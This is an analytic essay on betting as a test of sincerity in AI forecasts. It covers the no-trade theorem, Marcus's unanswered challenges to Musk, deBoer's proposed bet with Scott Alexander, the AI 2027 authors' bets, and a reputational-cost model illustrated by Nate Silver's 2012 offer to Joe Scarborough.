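Suppose they are in situation 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and 4 is twice as likely, so she gives the claim a two-thirds chance of being true. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, and by the same arithmetic gives the claim a two-thirds chance of being false. Each expects to gain 33 cents, so if they think no further, they bet. They still bet if Ann only checks whether Ben would want to, because he would have reason to accept in both 3 and 4, and so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

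The bet collapses if each of them fully works out how the other would reason:

1. In situation 1, Ben knows that the claim is probably true, so he refuses.
2. If Ann knows that it is 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, it must therefore be 2, where she has only a 25% chance of winning. She refuses in both situations.
3. In situation 5, Ann knows that the claim is probably false, so she refuses. If Ben knows that it is 4 or 5 and Ann accepts, it must be 4, where he has only a 25% chance of winning. He refuses in both situations.
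4. In situation 3, Ann now knows that Ben would refuse if it were 4, and Ben knows that Ann would refuse if it were 2. If both accept, it must be 3, where the bet is a coin toss.

Neither person can expect to gain from the bet, so both will refuse it if they dislike risk even slightly. Yet each sincerely believed, based on their own information alone, that they had a two-thirds chance of being right.

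The general proof starts with people who have already made every deal that suits all of them, and who then receive private information. Suppose they now find a new bet that everyone wants, and everyone knows that everyone wants it, knows that the others know, and so on. They could have agreed at the start to make that bet whenever those circumstances arose. That agreement would have suited all of them, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every such deal. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about not wanting to join any club that would accept him.

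*Learning and Belief Based Trade* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) describes a simpler version, in which everyone has the same *prior*, meaning the probabilities a person starts with before seeing any private evidence. This assumption is the one that most clearly fails in arguments about AI. Grilo's and Colbourn's estimates of extinction risk, for example, are so far apart that it is hard to see what private information could explain the gap. Two people with such different priors can both expect to gain from a bet, and both can know this without suspecting that the other has private information.

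Milgrom and Stokey's own version allows people to start from different priors, but it assumes that they have already made all the bets those differences justify and that they agree about how to interpret new evidence. People who argue about AI have made very few such bets, and they often disagree about what a high benchmark score means.

The theorem therefore can't explain why bets on AI are so scarce, though adverse selection can still justify particular refusals, especially when one side has inside knowledge. Fudenberg and Levine stress that people do bet in practice, and need some further motive to do so, such as enjoyment. They also show that betting without such a motive stops even if people reason less carefully than Ann and Ben, because those who keep losing eventually learn to quit. Bets on AI take years to settle, so hardly anyone has had the chance to learn this way.

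The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the culture that produced many of these bets. The LessWrong essay *Kelly Bet or Update?* describes that culture as holding both that people should bet on their disagreements and that honest, rational people who trust each other should not have lasting ones. By the second standard, when two people who trust each other bet on doom, at least one of them has already made a mistake.

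### A custom borrowed from traders

One reader of deBoer's challenge to Scott Alexander argued that the betting norm came from traders, for whom it makes sense because someone who bets all day and suddenly won't is suspicious. The reader thought it wrong to apply the same test to normal people. Another reader asked why anyone should care what a normal person thinks about AI unless that person bets. But this second reader mainly wanted clear conditions and a result, and didn't mind whether deBoer and Alexander staked any money. A person who refuses to bet can still state clear conditions, as Sumner did with his election forecast.

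A refusal to bet is always weak evidence of bluffing when most sincere people would refuse too. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an onlooker thinks someone is 50% likely to be bluffing and that 90% of bluffers would refuse a certain bet. If only 20% of sincere traders would refuse it, a trader's refusal raises the chance of bluffing to 82%. If 80% of sincere people who don't trade would refuse it, a refusal from one of them raises the chance only to 53%. A refusal should count for more among people who have adopted the norm of betting on their beliefs. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, has a page that describes betting as "rationally virtuous".

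A person may also refuse a bet because its terms don't test the point in dispute. In a comment on Econlib (2009), the economist Barkley Rosser defended Krugman's refusal and called Mankiw's challenge macho posturing. He thought the real dispute was whether the government's stimulus would work. Mankiw had proposed to bet on an official growth forecast that Rosser considered too optimistic, and the stimulus could work even if growth fell a little short of that forecast.

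Other commenters replied that Krugman and Mankiw had been arguing about that forecast all along, and that negotiating a better measure is a normal part of betting. One of them, Jonathan, thought honest debate was better than a bet, and a bet was better than trading insults. He suggested that Krugman accept the bet, propose a different one, or apologize for accusing Mankiw of dishonesty and go back to debating the question.

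Even the critics think bets and refusals can be informative. Dourado accepts that Tabarrok is basically right to call a bet a tax on bullshit. He also thinks the prospect of winning should often outweigh the drawbacks of betting, so onlookers can learn something from a refusal. Cowen has bet against Caplan, though he says it was mostly for fun.

Sumner has so far turned down all bets, and Cowen defends the right to do so. Someone with this general policy refuses bets on claims they are sure of as well as claims they doubt, so a refusal reveals almost nothing about their confidence in any one claim. Sumner's election forecast is a good counterexample to Caplan's view that refusing to bet at all is a sign that people know they are ignorant.

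Someone who bets on other subjects and declines only when the subject is AI can't appeal to a general policy against betting. If they object to the terms, they can make a counteroffer. Someone who rejects every date, measure, stake and set of odds, suggests no alternative, and still claims to be nearly certain is probably bluffing.

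## What declined challenges show about sincerity

Gary Marcus has twice challenged Elon Musk to bet on AGI, and Musk has never replied. The first challenge came around the start of June 2022, after Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it would not, and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. Other experts soon brought the total to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022).

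Musk would have needed an AI that passed at least three of five tests, which Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Two were following a film well enough to explain the characters' motives and answering questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The last two were writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

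These terms were fairly close to what Musk had said. The date was his own, and anyone who thinks an event "most likely" should expect to profit from a bet on it at equal stakes. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, said passing the tests would be real progress. The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the website of the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded. Miles Brundage, who thinks rapid progress is possible, later accepted a bet on tasks that Marcus took from his own earlier proposals.

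Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was a hunch. But Musk may have believed AGI would arrive by 2029 and thought the bet used the wrong tests for it, or he may never have considered the bet. The challengers themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so he had little to gain by negotiating.

In 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, guessing that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year". Marcus answered with an open letter in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He offered to bet $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply.

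A few days later Marcus wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." He took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can. To win, Marcus and Hankejh would have needed only one intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't, and Marcus thought there might be thousands. His examples ranged from learning a new video game within hours to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

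This is a weaker excuse for Musk than it seems. Marcus thought the bet was a bad one because he thought the forecast was almost certainly false, and Musk, if sincere, would have disagreed. A better excuse is that Marcus chose the strictest reading of "smarter". A person can be smarter than a colleague without being better at everything, and Musk may have used the word in a similar sense.

The bet's deadline also matters. Suppose Musk gave his forecast a 60% chance of coming true between mid-2025 and mid-2026, split equally before and after New Year. He could fairly say "probably around the end of next year". But he would give AI only a 30% chance of arriving before Marcus's deadline, so at even money he would expect to lose 40 cents per dollar staked.

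### How much silence can show

One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, which put the probability that he wouldn't at 93%. Marcus agreed. If observers were already that sure, they could learn very little from Musk's silence.

Suppose an onlooker thought beforehand that Musk was 50% likely to be bluffing, and made the most damning assumption, that a bluffing Musk would be certain to ignore the bet. Dividing 0.5 by 0.93, the overall chance that Musk would ignore it, raises the onlooker's estimate that he was bluffing to only 54%. An acceptance would have been much more informative, because on the same assumption only a sincere Musk could have accepted.

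The 2022 silence is somewhat better evidence, since the terms were closer to Musk's words and left him seven years. Musk also doesn't seem to have a general policy against betting. The writer Sam Harris says the two of them made a bet about COVID-19 in 2020, which ended in a dispute. But very famous people, sincere or not, ignore most of what strangers propose to them.

### A normal economy until 2029

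Scott Alexander did answer Freddie deBoer's challenge. In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet him $5,000 that the US economy would remain "normal" for three years. DeBoer defined "normal" with 17 conditions, and he would lose if any of them was false on February 14, 2029. The table lists the conditions with prices from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a set of play-money prediction markets on the conditions. A price of 89% means traders as a group gave the condition roughly an 89% chance of holding.

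| Condition | Price |
|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| Median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
| Five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
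| Median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labor force | 87% |
| S&P 500 is between 60% down and 225% up | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Richest 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| College graduates' earnings premium is at least 30% | 87% |
| Real GDP is between 30% down and 35% up | 86% |
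| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Productivity growth has not exceeded 8% in any year or 20% over the three years | 78% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

Most of these limits are very wide. DeBoer would still win if real GDP grew by 10% a year for three years, which one trader pointed out would be extraordinary for a developed economy. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer argued in his defense that 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure for someone who really expects AI to destroy half of all jobs.

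Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, meaning that he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. He added that such large economic effects might take a few more years, and wrote, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game". Precariat Musings, a newsletter that quoted the reply, described it as a conditional acceptance. TBPN Digest, summarizing a February 18 interview with deBoer, wrote that Alexander "balked".

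DeBoer considered the reply a *motte-and-bailey*, which means making an extravagant claim and then retreating to a modest one when challenged. In the interview he cited a prediction, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. He complained that people who make such claims ask for longer deadlines as soon as anyone presses them.

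The charge holds only if the same person made both claims. DeBoer had picked Alexander partly as a "signatory" of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and rapidly becomes superhuman. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. But four other people wrote the content. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Alexander volunteered to rewrite their text in a more engaging style.

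Alexander had also said when the scenario came out that he expected things to go more slowly. *My AI Opinions*, his June 2026 list of forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, quotes him as writing then that there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". His answer to deBoer was therefore consistent with his earlier position.

DeBoer's frustration is still understandable. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, and someone who remembers only the title could reasonably think everyone involved expected AGI in 2027.

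### Why even money was a bad price

DeBoer put up $5,000 and named no odds, so his offer is most naturally read as an even-money bet. Anyone who gives the event less than a 50% chance should expect to lose such a bet, however sincerely they fear it. Alexander's June list gives a rough idea of his own odds. He gives AGI, which he defines as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

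A straight line between the first two dates gives about a 29% chance of AGI by February 2029. If AGI upended the economy immediately, that would also be his chance of seeing this happen by then. But he expects a delay, which he calls the *diffusion gap*, between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

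If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then spreads within three years is 25% of 25%, or about 6%. Even in that case, AI might not be doing half of knowledge work until 2030, after deBoer's deadline. The estimates probably aren't independent, since an AI that arrives early may also help companies adopt it quickly, but the 29% figure allows for the most extreme case of such dependence.

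These figures don't give Alexander's exact chance of winning. Some of deBoer's conditions could fail well before AI did half of all knowledge work, and others could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The condition about occupational categories is the most likely to fail. DeBoer didn't say whether he meant the Bureau of Labor Statistics' broad groups or its detailed occupations, some of which are very small. One trader in Manifold's market on the whole bet, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, suggested that interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable. The LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

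The economist Arnold Kling also thought the clause rash. Without it, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, even though he expects AI to have a large effect and thinks many or all of the limits will be broken within six to eight years. In his view, the main dispute was over the date, which Alexander wanted to change.

### Seventeen conditions at once

The market on the whole bet put deBoer's chance of winning at 61%, even though he needed all 17 conditions to hold. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding and they were all independent, the chance that all of them held would be 17%. Multiplying the actual prices in the table gives only 8%.

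If the prices are right, the conditions must be strongly correlated. The chance that all 17 hold can't exceed the 71% chance that the weakest one, the occupational clause, holds. Traders gave all 17 a 61% chance of holding together, which left only a 10% chance that the occupational clause would hold while another condition failed. But they separately gave the productivity condition a 22% chance of failing. More than half of that 22% must therefore fall in futures where some occupation also loses half its jobs. If the two conditions were independent, less than a third would.

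Some correlation is easy to explain, because an AI that could do most office work would raise productivity, shrink professional employment and shift income toward company owners, all within a few years. In three uneventful years, nothing would come close to breaching any of the limits.

But traders may also have priced the individual conditions too low. Someone certain that unemployment would stay under 18% could pay 89 units of play money and get 100 back in 2029, but a return of about 4% a year is a weak reason to tie up an account for so long. One trader thought that every condition except the occupational one had at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If so, the chance that any of the other 16 fails is at most 1.6%, and the bet is almost entirely about whether one occupation shrinks by half. Alexander could then win $5,000 even if the world looked just as deBoer had predicted.

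The next table shows how an even-money bet would have looked to Alexander at several estimates of his chance of winning. The last column gives the amount deBoer would have had to stake against Alexander's $5,000 for Alexander to break even.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance that deBoer loses | Alexander's expected result | Break-even stake for deBoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's AGI dates, with instant economic effects | 29% | −$2,100 | $12,200 |
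| Manifold's market on the whole bet | 39% | −$1,100 | $7,800 |
| Kling, leaving aside the occupational clause | 40% | −$1,000 | $7,500 |
| 17 independent conditions at 90% each | 83% | +$3,300 | $1,000 |

Only the last estimate makes the bet attractive, and it rests on an assumption that hardly anyone would defend. Alexander asked for a later date at the same odds rather than better odds with the 2029 deadline, and the two are equally ordinary ways to bargain.

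His 2036 offer was arguably generous. His June estimates imply a slightly less than 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2036, if the estimates are independent and their probabilities are spread evenly between the dates he gives. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 but doesn't take over more than half of jobs until the late 2030s.

DeBoer had a good reason not to accept "the same bet" either. His limits were meant for three years. Over ten years, ordinary growth of 3.1% a year would take GDP past the 35% ceiling, and productivity growth of 1.9% a year would add up to more than 20%. TBPN Digest puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7%. He and Alexander would have had to rewrite much of the list, so deBoer's failure to take the counteroffer is no more proof of bluffing than Alexander's failure to take the original.

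### The *AI 2027* authors ask for bets

*AI 2027* invited challenges when it was published. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to find a bet with anyone who disagreed with a forecast.

Many people responded. A few weeks later, a blog post by the AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, described two confirmed bets and a backlog of offers still under review. Diego Basch bet $100 at even money that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge.

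The other bet, with the researcher Jan Kulveit, compared two forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. Many readers thought the earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, had held up well. Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than the earlier forecast as of April 2028. He would pay $800 if he was wrong and receive $100 if he was right, so he needed to be more than 89% confident to expect a profit. The possible judges included the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time.

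The blog post's writer thought the team was "basically giving money away" to Kulveit, and so apparently gave the new scenario less than an 11% chance of matching the old one. The team took the bet anyway, which shows that someone there, presumably Kokotajlo, thought the chance was higher than 11%, but not that anyone was confident in the scenario.

The authors complained that most of the offers were the same bet, on whether AI would set off an explosion of self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, and that they could take it only so many times "before it gets boring". They had a better reason than boredom to decline, because twenty $100 bets on the same event amount to a single $2,000 bet, while twenty independent bets would probably produce a mix of wins and losses.

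They asked instead for conditional bets, such as one on what would happen if there were an explosion in 2027 or 2028. Usually nobody pays if the condition isn't met, so such bets would test the rest of the scenario without adding to the money staked on its date.

It is unclear how many more bets they agreed to. One bettor has since described another bet, that US economic growth would not average more than 20% a year over any five-year period ending by 2030. That rate is about one and a half times the record set during the Second World War. The same bettor wrote as though the team no longer accepted bets, so the program had apparently closed by early 2026.

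Even-money bets on 2027 or 2028 would also have been unattractive by the authors' own estimates. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the team saw 2027 as close to the modal (single most likely) year for AI to start automating all human work. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing but had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so even the $100 bet with Basch was slightly unfavorable by his estimate.

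Even the most likely year for an event can have a low probability. The team's blog post gives an example with invented figures, in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. A scenario made of the most likely events leaves out all three, because each probably won't happen. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An author could therefore sincerely consider the scenario the best single guess and still refuse to bet on its date at even money.

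### Which refusals count

A refusal is good evidence of bluffing when the bet's terms follow from the person's stated belief. The bet has to be about the event they predicted, by the date they gave, at odds that clearly favor them given the probability they stated.

Few challenges meet this standard, even when the challenger tries. After Alexander published his June list, a reader offered to bet $3,000 against his $1,000 that employment in knowledge work would not be collapsing by the end of 2027. The reader reasoned that someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 should accept odds of 3:1. But with a 25% chance of winning, Alexander could expect only to break even at those odds. He had also predicted that AI might be *able* to do most knowledge work by then, with job losses coming years later.

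A better offer would be for the challenger to stake $5,000 against Alexander's $1,000 that no AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2027, with a judge whom both sides trust. If Alexander puts the chance of such an AI at 25%, he would expect to gain $500. If he refused, kept to his 25% estimate and suggested no other terms, readers would have good reason to doubt that he believed it.

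People who expect upheaval have accepted bets that break even at a fairly low chance of it. Holden Karnofsky's bet on world output breaks even at a 17% chance by 2044, although Caplan reports that Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period in history. The fast-growth side in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* needed a 20% chance by the end of 2033, and the two sides reached agreement on X within two days. By contrast, DeBoer's offer required a chance above 50% within three years.

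Many people who work on AI don't expect the kind of economic change that deBoer offered to bet against. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. Three years of that would raise GDP by about 8%, far below deBoer's 35% limit. An AI company employee with this view could turn down Alexander's side of the bet without contradicting their beliefs.

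DeBoer's terms would have been a better test of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, than of Alexander. In February 2026 Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks in white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. DeBoer's deadline would have allowed another year and a half for the effects to reach the employment figures. An even-money bet on the automation itself would test Suleyman's prediction more directly. If he declined that bet without proposing another date or odds, his refusal would be much stronger evidence of exaggeration than Alexander's request for seven more years.

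## What public figures risk besides money

Even a bet that matches a person's forecast exactly can be a bad one for them if enough people are watching. Winning raises their standing and losing lowers it, and these changes can matter far more than the money. The changes also differ from person to person, so the person challenged can risk much more of their reputation than the challenger does on the same bet.

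A simple model makes the comparison explicit. A person should accept a bet if

*p*(*b* + *G*) − (1 − *p*)(*s* + *L*) > −*D*

Here *p* is a public figure's own estimate of their chance of winning the bet, *b* is the money they would win, and *s* is the money they would lose. *G* is the dollar value of the standing they would gain by winning, *L* is the dollar value of the standing they would lose by losing, and *D* is the dollar value of what they would lose if people saw them decline.

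Suppose a critic offers an executive an even-money bet of $10,000 on a forecast that the executive thinks is 70% likely to come true. Counting only money, the executive expects to gain $4,000. But suppose the executive also values the reputation gained by winning at $5,000 and the reputation lost by losing at $60,000. The bet is then worth 0.7 × $15,000 − 0.3 × $70,000, or −$10,500. The executive should decline despite believing the forecast, unless declining would be worse than losing $10,500. If declining did no harm, the executive would have to be more than 82% sure of the forecast before accepting.

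The critic, by contrast, may have more standing to gain than to lose. Suppose the critic privately thinks the executive is 70% likely to be right, but beating someone famous would bring standing worth $40,000, while being beaten would lose only $1,000 worth. With the $10,000 stake included, the critic expects to lose the bet but still values it at 0.3 × $50,000 − 0.7 × $11,000, or $7,300. A public offer to bet can therefore be as poor a guide to what someone believes as a refusal.

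These values are invented. The model's obvious weakness is that only the executive knows *L*, and a large enough *L* excuses any refusal. But better odds can offset *L*. With these values, the executive would break even if the critic staked $25,000 against the executive's $10,000, and at better odds the executive would need another reason to refuse.

### Why a good reputation is expensive to bet

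A well-regarded person who bets usually has more reputation to lose than to gain. Suppose good forecasters win 80% of their bets and poor ones win 50%. If the audience is 90% sure that someone is a good forecaster, a win raises that figure to about 94% and a loss cuts it to 78%, so the possible loss is about three times the possible gain. If the audience is only 10% sure, as it might be about an unknown, a win raises the figure to 15% and a loss lowers it to 4%, which are nearly equal changes.

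*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) formally models a similar choice. An expert with some private information recommends either a risky option or a safe one. If the organization tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked and revises their opinion of the expert, whereas the safe option reveals nothing and leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above a cutoff, which is calculated with the same formula that gives 82% for the executive.

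Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the cutoff rises with reputation if the damage from failure, relative to the reward for success, also rises enough. Senior experts would then take fewer risks than junior ones but succeed more often when they did. The condition doesn't always hold, and they give counterexamples. In the forecasting example, an audience that was 99% sure of someone would still be about 98% sure after a loss, so a few people may be so admired that one lost bet hardly hurts them.

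Their model also assumes that the expert loses nothing by playing safe, which in effect sets *D* at zero. Bryan Caplan wants to change that. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he wrote that "people who don't bet are knaves". If enough people agreed with him, the executive would have to accept the bet.

Fame makes accepting a bet riskier, but at present it probably also makes declining easier. Dourado often received belligerent and offbeat challenges, and he supposed that Tyler Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, received many times more. Nobody expects someone like Cowen to answer them all, and Scott Sumner feared that accepting one challenge would only bring more.

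The features that make a bet persuasive also make losing it damaging. According to *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, listeners tend to trust a claim more when the speaker takes more responsibility for it, and to hold that speaker more accountable if it proves false. A bet is an unusually strong way of taking responsibility. An executive who says AGI is "probably" coming by 2029 can later defend the prediction by pointing to the word "probably", but can't use that defense after losing a bet on it.

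### Critics, executives, researchers and officials

Gary Marcus's 2022 challenge to Elon Musk shows that a challenger can gain attention even if no bet is made. Wadhwa and Marcus report that Marcus's newsletter had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours. The World Summit AI conference later offered to host a debate. Marcus may have wanted the attention, but he and Wadhwa said their purpose was to make people who hype AI stand by their claims.

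They also suggested that Musk had a motive, since optimistic talk about AI may help Tesla by distracting people from problems with its self-driving software. This too is an inference, because Musk has never explained his silence. But an executive might well be wary of betting, because a lost bet would give investors a dated, undeniable example of a bad forecast. If that took even a hundredth of a percent off the value of a $1 trillion company, its shareholders would lose $100 million, ten times the largest sum anyone has offered to bet Musk. On the other hand, Musk had already promised self-driving taxis that failed to appear on time, so one more public miss might have done him very little harm.

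Among researchers, even the odds of a bet can affect someone's standing. Miles Brundage gave Gary Marcus 10:1 odds in their bet, so Marcus can expect to profit if he gives himself more than a 9% chance of winning. Some readers might conclude that he is barely more confident than that. Marcus and Brundage have since updated the published terms to advise readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds". They were evidently worried about this misreading, though they don't mention any particular complaint.

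There is much less evidence about politicians and officials. A reader of Caplan's blog recalled on Econlib that Mitt Romney was widely criticized for offering Rick Perry a $10,000 bet during a televised debate in the 2012 Republican primaries. The reader thought the size of the offer drew attention to Romney's wealth. An official who bet on an AI disaster would presumably face worse criticism, since they would appear to profit from failing to prevent it. Their employer's trading rules might also forbid the bet.

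Another reader pointed out that politicians can easily avoid such challenges by sticking to claims that nobody can measure, such as that there will be more jobs with a law than without it. If public figures were penalized for refusing to bet, some might respond by making vaguer forecasts, which is the opposite of what Caplan wants.

### Nate Silver and the *New York Times*

In the fall of 2012, Nate Silver was forecasting the US presidential election on his *New York Times* blog. His model gave Barack Obama about an 80% chance of winning. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, wrote that anyone who thought the race was "anything but a toss-up" was an ideologue and a joke.

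On November 1, Silver answered on Twitter, "If you think it's a toss-up, let's bet." The loser would donate $1,000 to the American Red Cross (Rieder, 2012, *Score This One for Nate Silver*). Scarborough suggested that both donate, whoever won, and Silver responded by doubling the stakes (HuffPost, 2012). Later that day Scarborough agreed to give $1,000 after a reader offered to match it, but he never took the bet.

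His refusal was consistent with what he had said. Someone who thinks a race is a toss-up expects to gain nothing from an even-money bet on it, so Silver had given him no reason to accept except pride. By his own forecast, Silver could have staked $2,000 against $1,000 and still expected to come out ahead. Someone who believed the race was a toss-up would have expected to gain $500 at those odds, or to save the Red Cross's other donors that much.

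Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, who handled complaints about its journalism, called the offer "a bad idea" and "inappropriate". Mediaite's *NY Times’ Public Editor Deems Nate Silver’s Wager On Obama Win ‘Inappropriate’* reports that she agreed with Silver that a close popular vote did not make the result a toss-up. She objected that the bet would help critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the election. She also thought that by joining the *Times* he had gained credibility and given up the right to act as a free agent. In the model, his employer would bear part of *L*.

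Silver told her that the offer was "half playful and half serious". He said that Scarborough had been calling him an idiot and a partisan, and that he wanted Scarborough "to put some integrity behind it". He added that he had nothing to gain, since the money was for charity.

Alex Tabarrok replied on Marginal Revolution that Sullivan had treated betting as unseemly without giving an argument against it. The best argument he could find for her view was that a bet gives a forecaster a stake in the result. He proposed letting chance pick the forecaster's side, which is a good answer to that worry, but Silver had offered to bet on Obama. The proposal also doesn't address Sullivan's concern about appearances, because hostile readers might not have cared how Silver came to have money on the race.

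Rieder, who edited the *American Journalism Review*, thought that Silver's reputation already depended on the forecast, since everyone would soon know if he was wrong, and that backing a prediction with cash was no more partisan than making it. In the model, *L* should therefore include only the standing that a person would lose by losing the bet, beyond what they would lose by being wrong without one. This extra loss is probably very small for someone who publishes exact probabilities a few days before an election. People who make vague forecasts about distant events have much more to lose by betting, because without a bet hardly anyone would notice their mistakes.

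Obama won, and Silver's forecast was right in every state. Scarborough apologized in a Politico column for "leaning in too hard", Salon (2012) reported. The two men met on Scarborough's show two weeks after the election. HuffPost (2012) wrote that Scarborough had lost their bet, and that he said a donation had been made to hurricane relief in Silver's name. University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle* reports, more accurately, that Scarborough refused the bet, and adds that Silver gave $1,000 to charity himself.

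So declining did not protect Scarborough from being remembered as the loser. If the executive in the example expected to lose the full $60,000 of standing whenever the forecast failed, even after declining, the expected loss from declining would be 0.3 × $60,000, or $18,000, and accepting would be the better choice. But few challenges get as much publicity as Silver's, and most people who ignore one can expect the public to forget it.

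By October 2024, Silver was publishing on his own website and no longer worked for a newspaper that his bets could embarrass. When the investor Keith Rabois called him a buffoon and offered to bet $100,000 that Donald Trump would win Florida by at least eight points, Silver told him to have a lawyer draw up a contract. The exchange reported in Mediaite's *Nate Silver Casually Makes $100k Bet With Pro-Trump Investor* (2024) ends with that demand, although the headline calls it a bet.

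### Why most groups disapprove of bets

Columbia Journalism Review saw the dispute between Sullivan and Silver as a clash between an institutional news culture and a digital, data-driven one. In "Why Do Bets Look Bad?", on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggests why most cultures side with Sullivan. He assumes that people talk mainly to show off their wit, intelligence and loyalties, and only secondarily to exchange information. They are supposed to move lightly from one topic to the next, so someone who offers to bet seems to care too much about being right on one of them.

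A bet also makes a conflict explicit. Two colleagues who disagree about when AGI will arrive can treat their disagreement as a misunderstanding or a useful exchange of views, but once they have bet, one of them has to lose. Hanson thinks this looks especially bad in a group whose members see themselves as allies. Because most bets are on sports, where people bet to show loyalty to a team, a bet on anything else can also look like taking sides. Sullivan feared readers would see Silver that way.

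People politely pretend that wealth has no bearing on who is right, and an offer to bet breaks that pretense, as Mitt Romney's offer to Rick Perry did. Even citing betting market odds can seem disloyal to one's group, because it brings outsiders' opinions into the conversation.

Arguments show confidence too, but Hanson thinks they avoid most of these problems. They take little to make, they carry no stated prize, and the speaker can pretend not to be aiming at anyone in particular. Hanson is speculating, and he offers no data on which of these effects matters most. His account fits the Silver case well, since Sullivan accepted both Silver's forecast and the argument for it, and objected only to the bet.

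If Hanson is right, many sincere people refuse bets just to avoid giving offense. The science blogger Razib Khan wrote in *Nate Silver will tax your crap!* that many people find betting on ideas transgressive. He had pressed doubters of the 2012 polls to bet so persistently that he came "close to harassing them", but very few accepted. He concluded that most of the others were bullshitters, perhaps without knowing it. But the distaste he described weakens this conclusion, because people who feel it would refuse to bet whatever they believed.

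### Lowering the reputational stake

The table shows how several changes would affect the value of the executive's bet, which was −$10,500 in its original form.

| Change to the bet | Value to the executive |
|---|---|
| Both sides stake $100 instead of $10,000 | −$14,460 |
| Loser pays a charity, and the executive places no value on the donation | −$17,500 |
| Audience is half as hard on losers | −$1,500 |
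| Critic stakes $25,000 against the executive's $10,000 | $0 |
| Nobody else learns of the bet | +$4,000 |

Betting a smaller sum helps only if the audience then takes the bet less seriously. Otherwise, the bet becomes less attractive to a confident person, because the potential winnings shrink but the potential embarrassment doesn't. One reader of Caplan's 2016 post thought public humiliation was the real penalty for losing such bets. Another replied that in that case Caplan should bet a dollar and call it a public prediction.

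Winning a bet on a disaster can be uncomfortable even when the sum is small. The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties. When a writer congratulated him on winning because of COVID-19, Rees answered, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan." The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* explains that he feared identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China.

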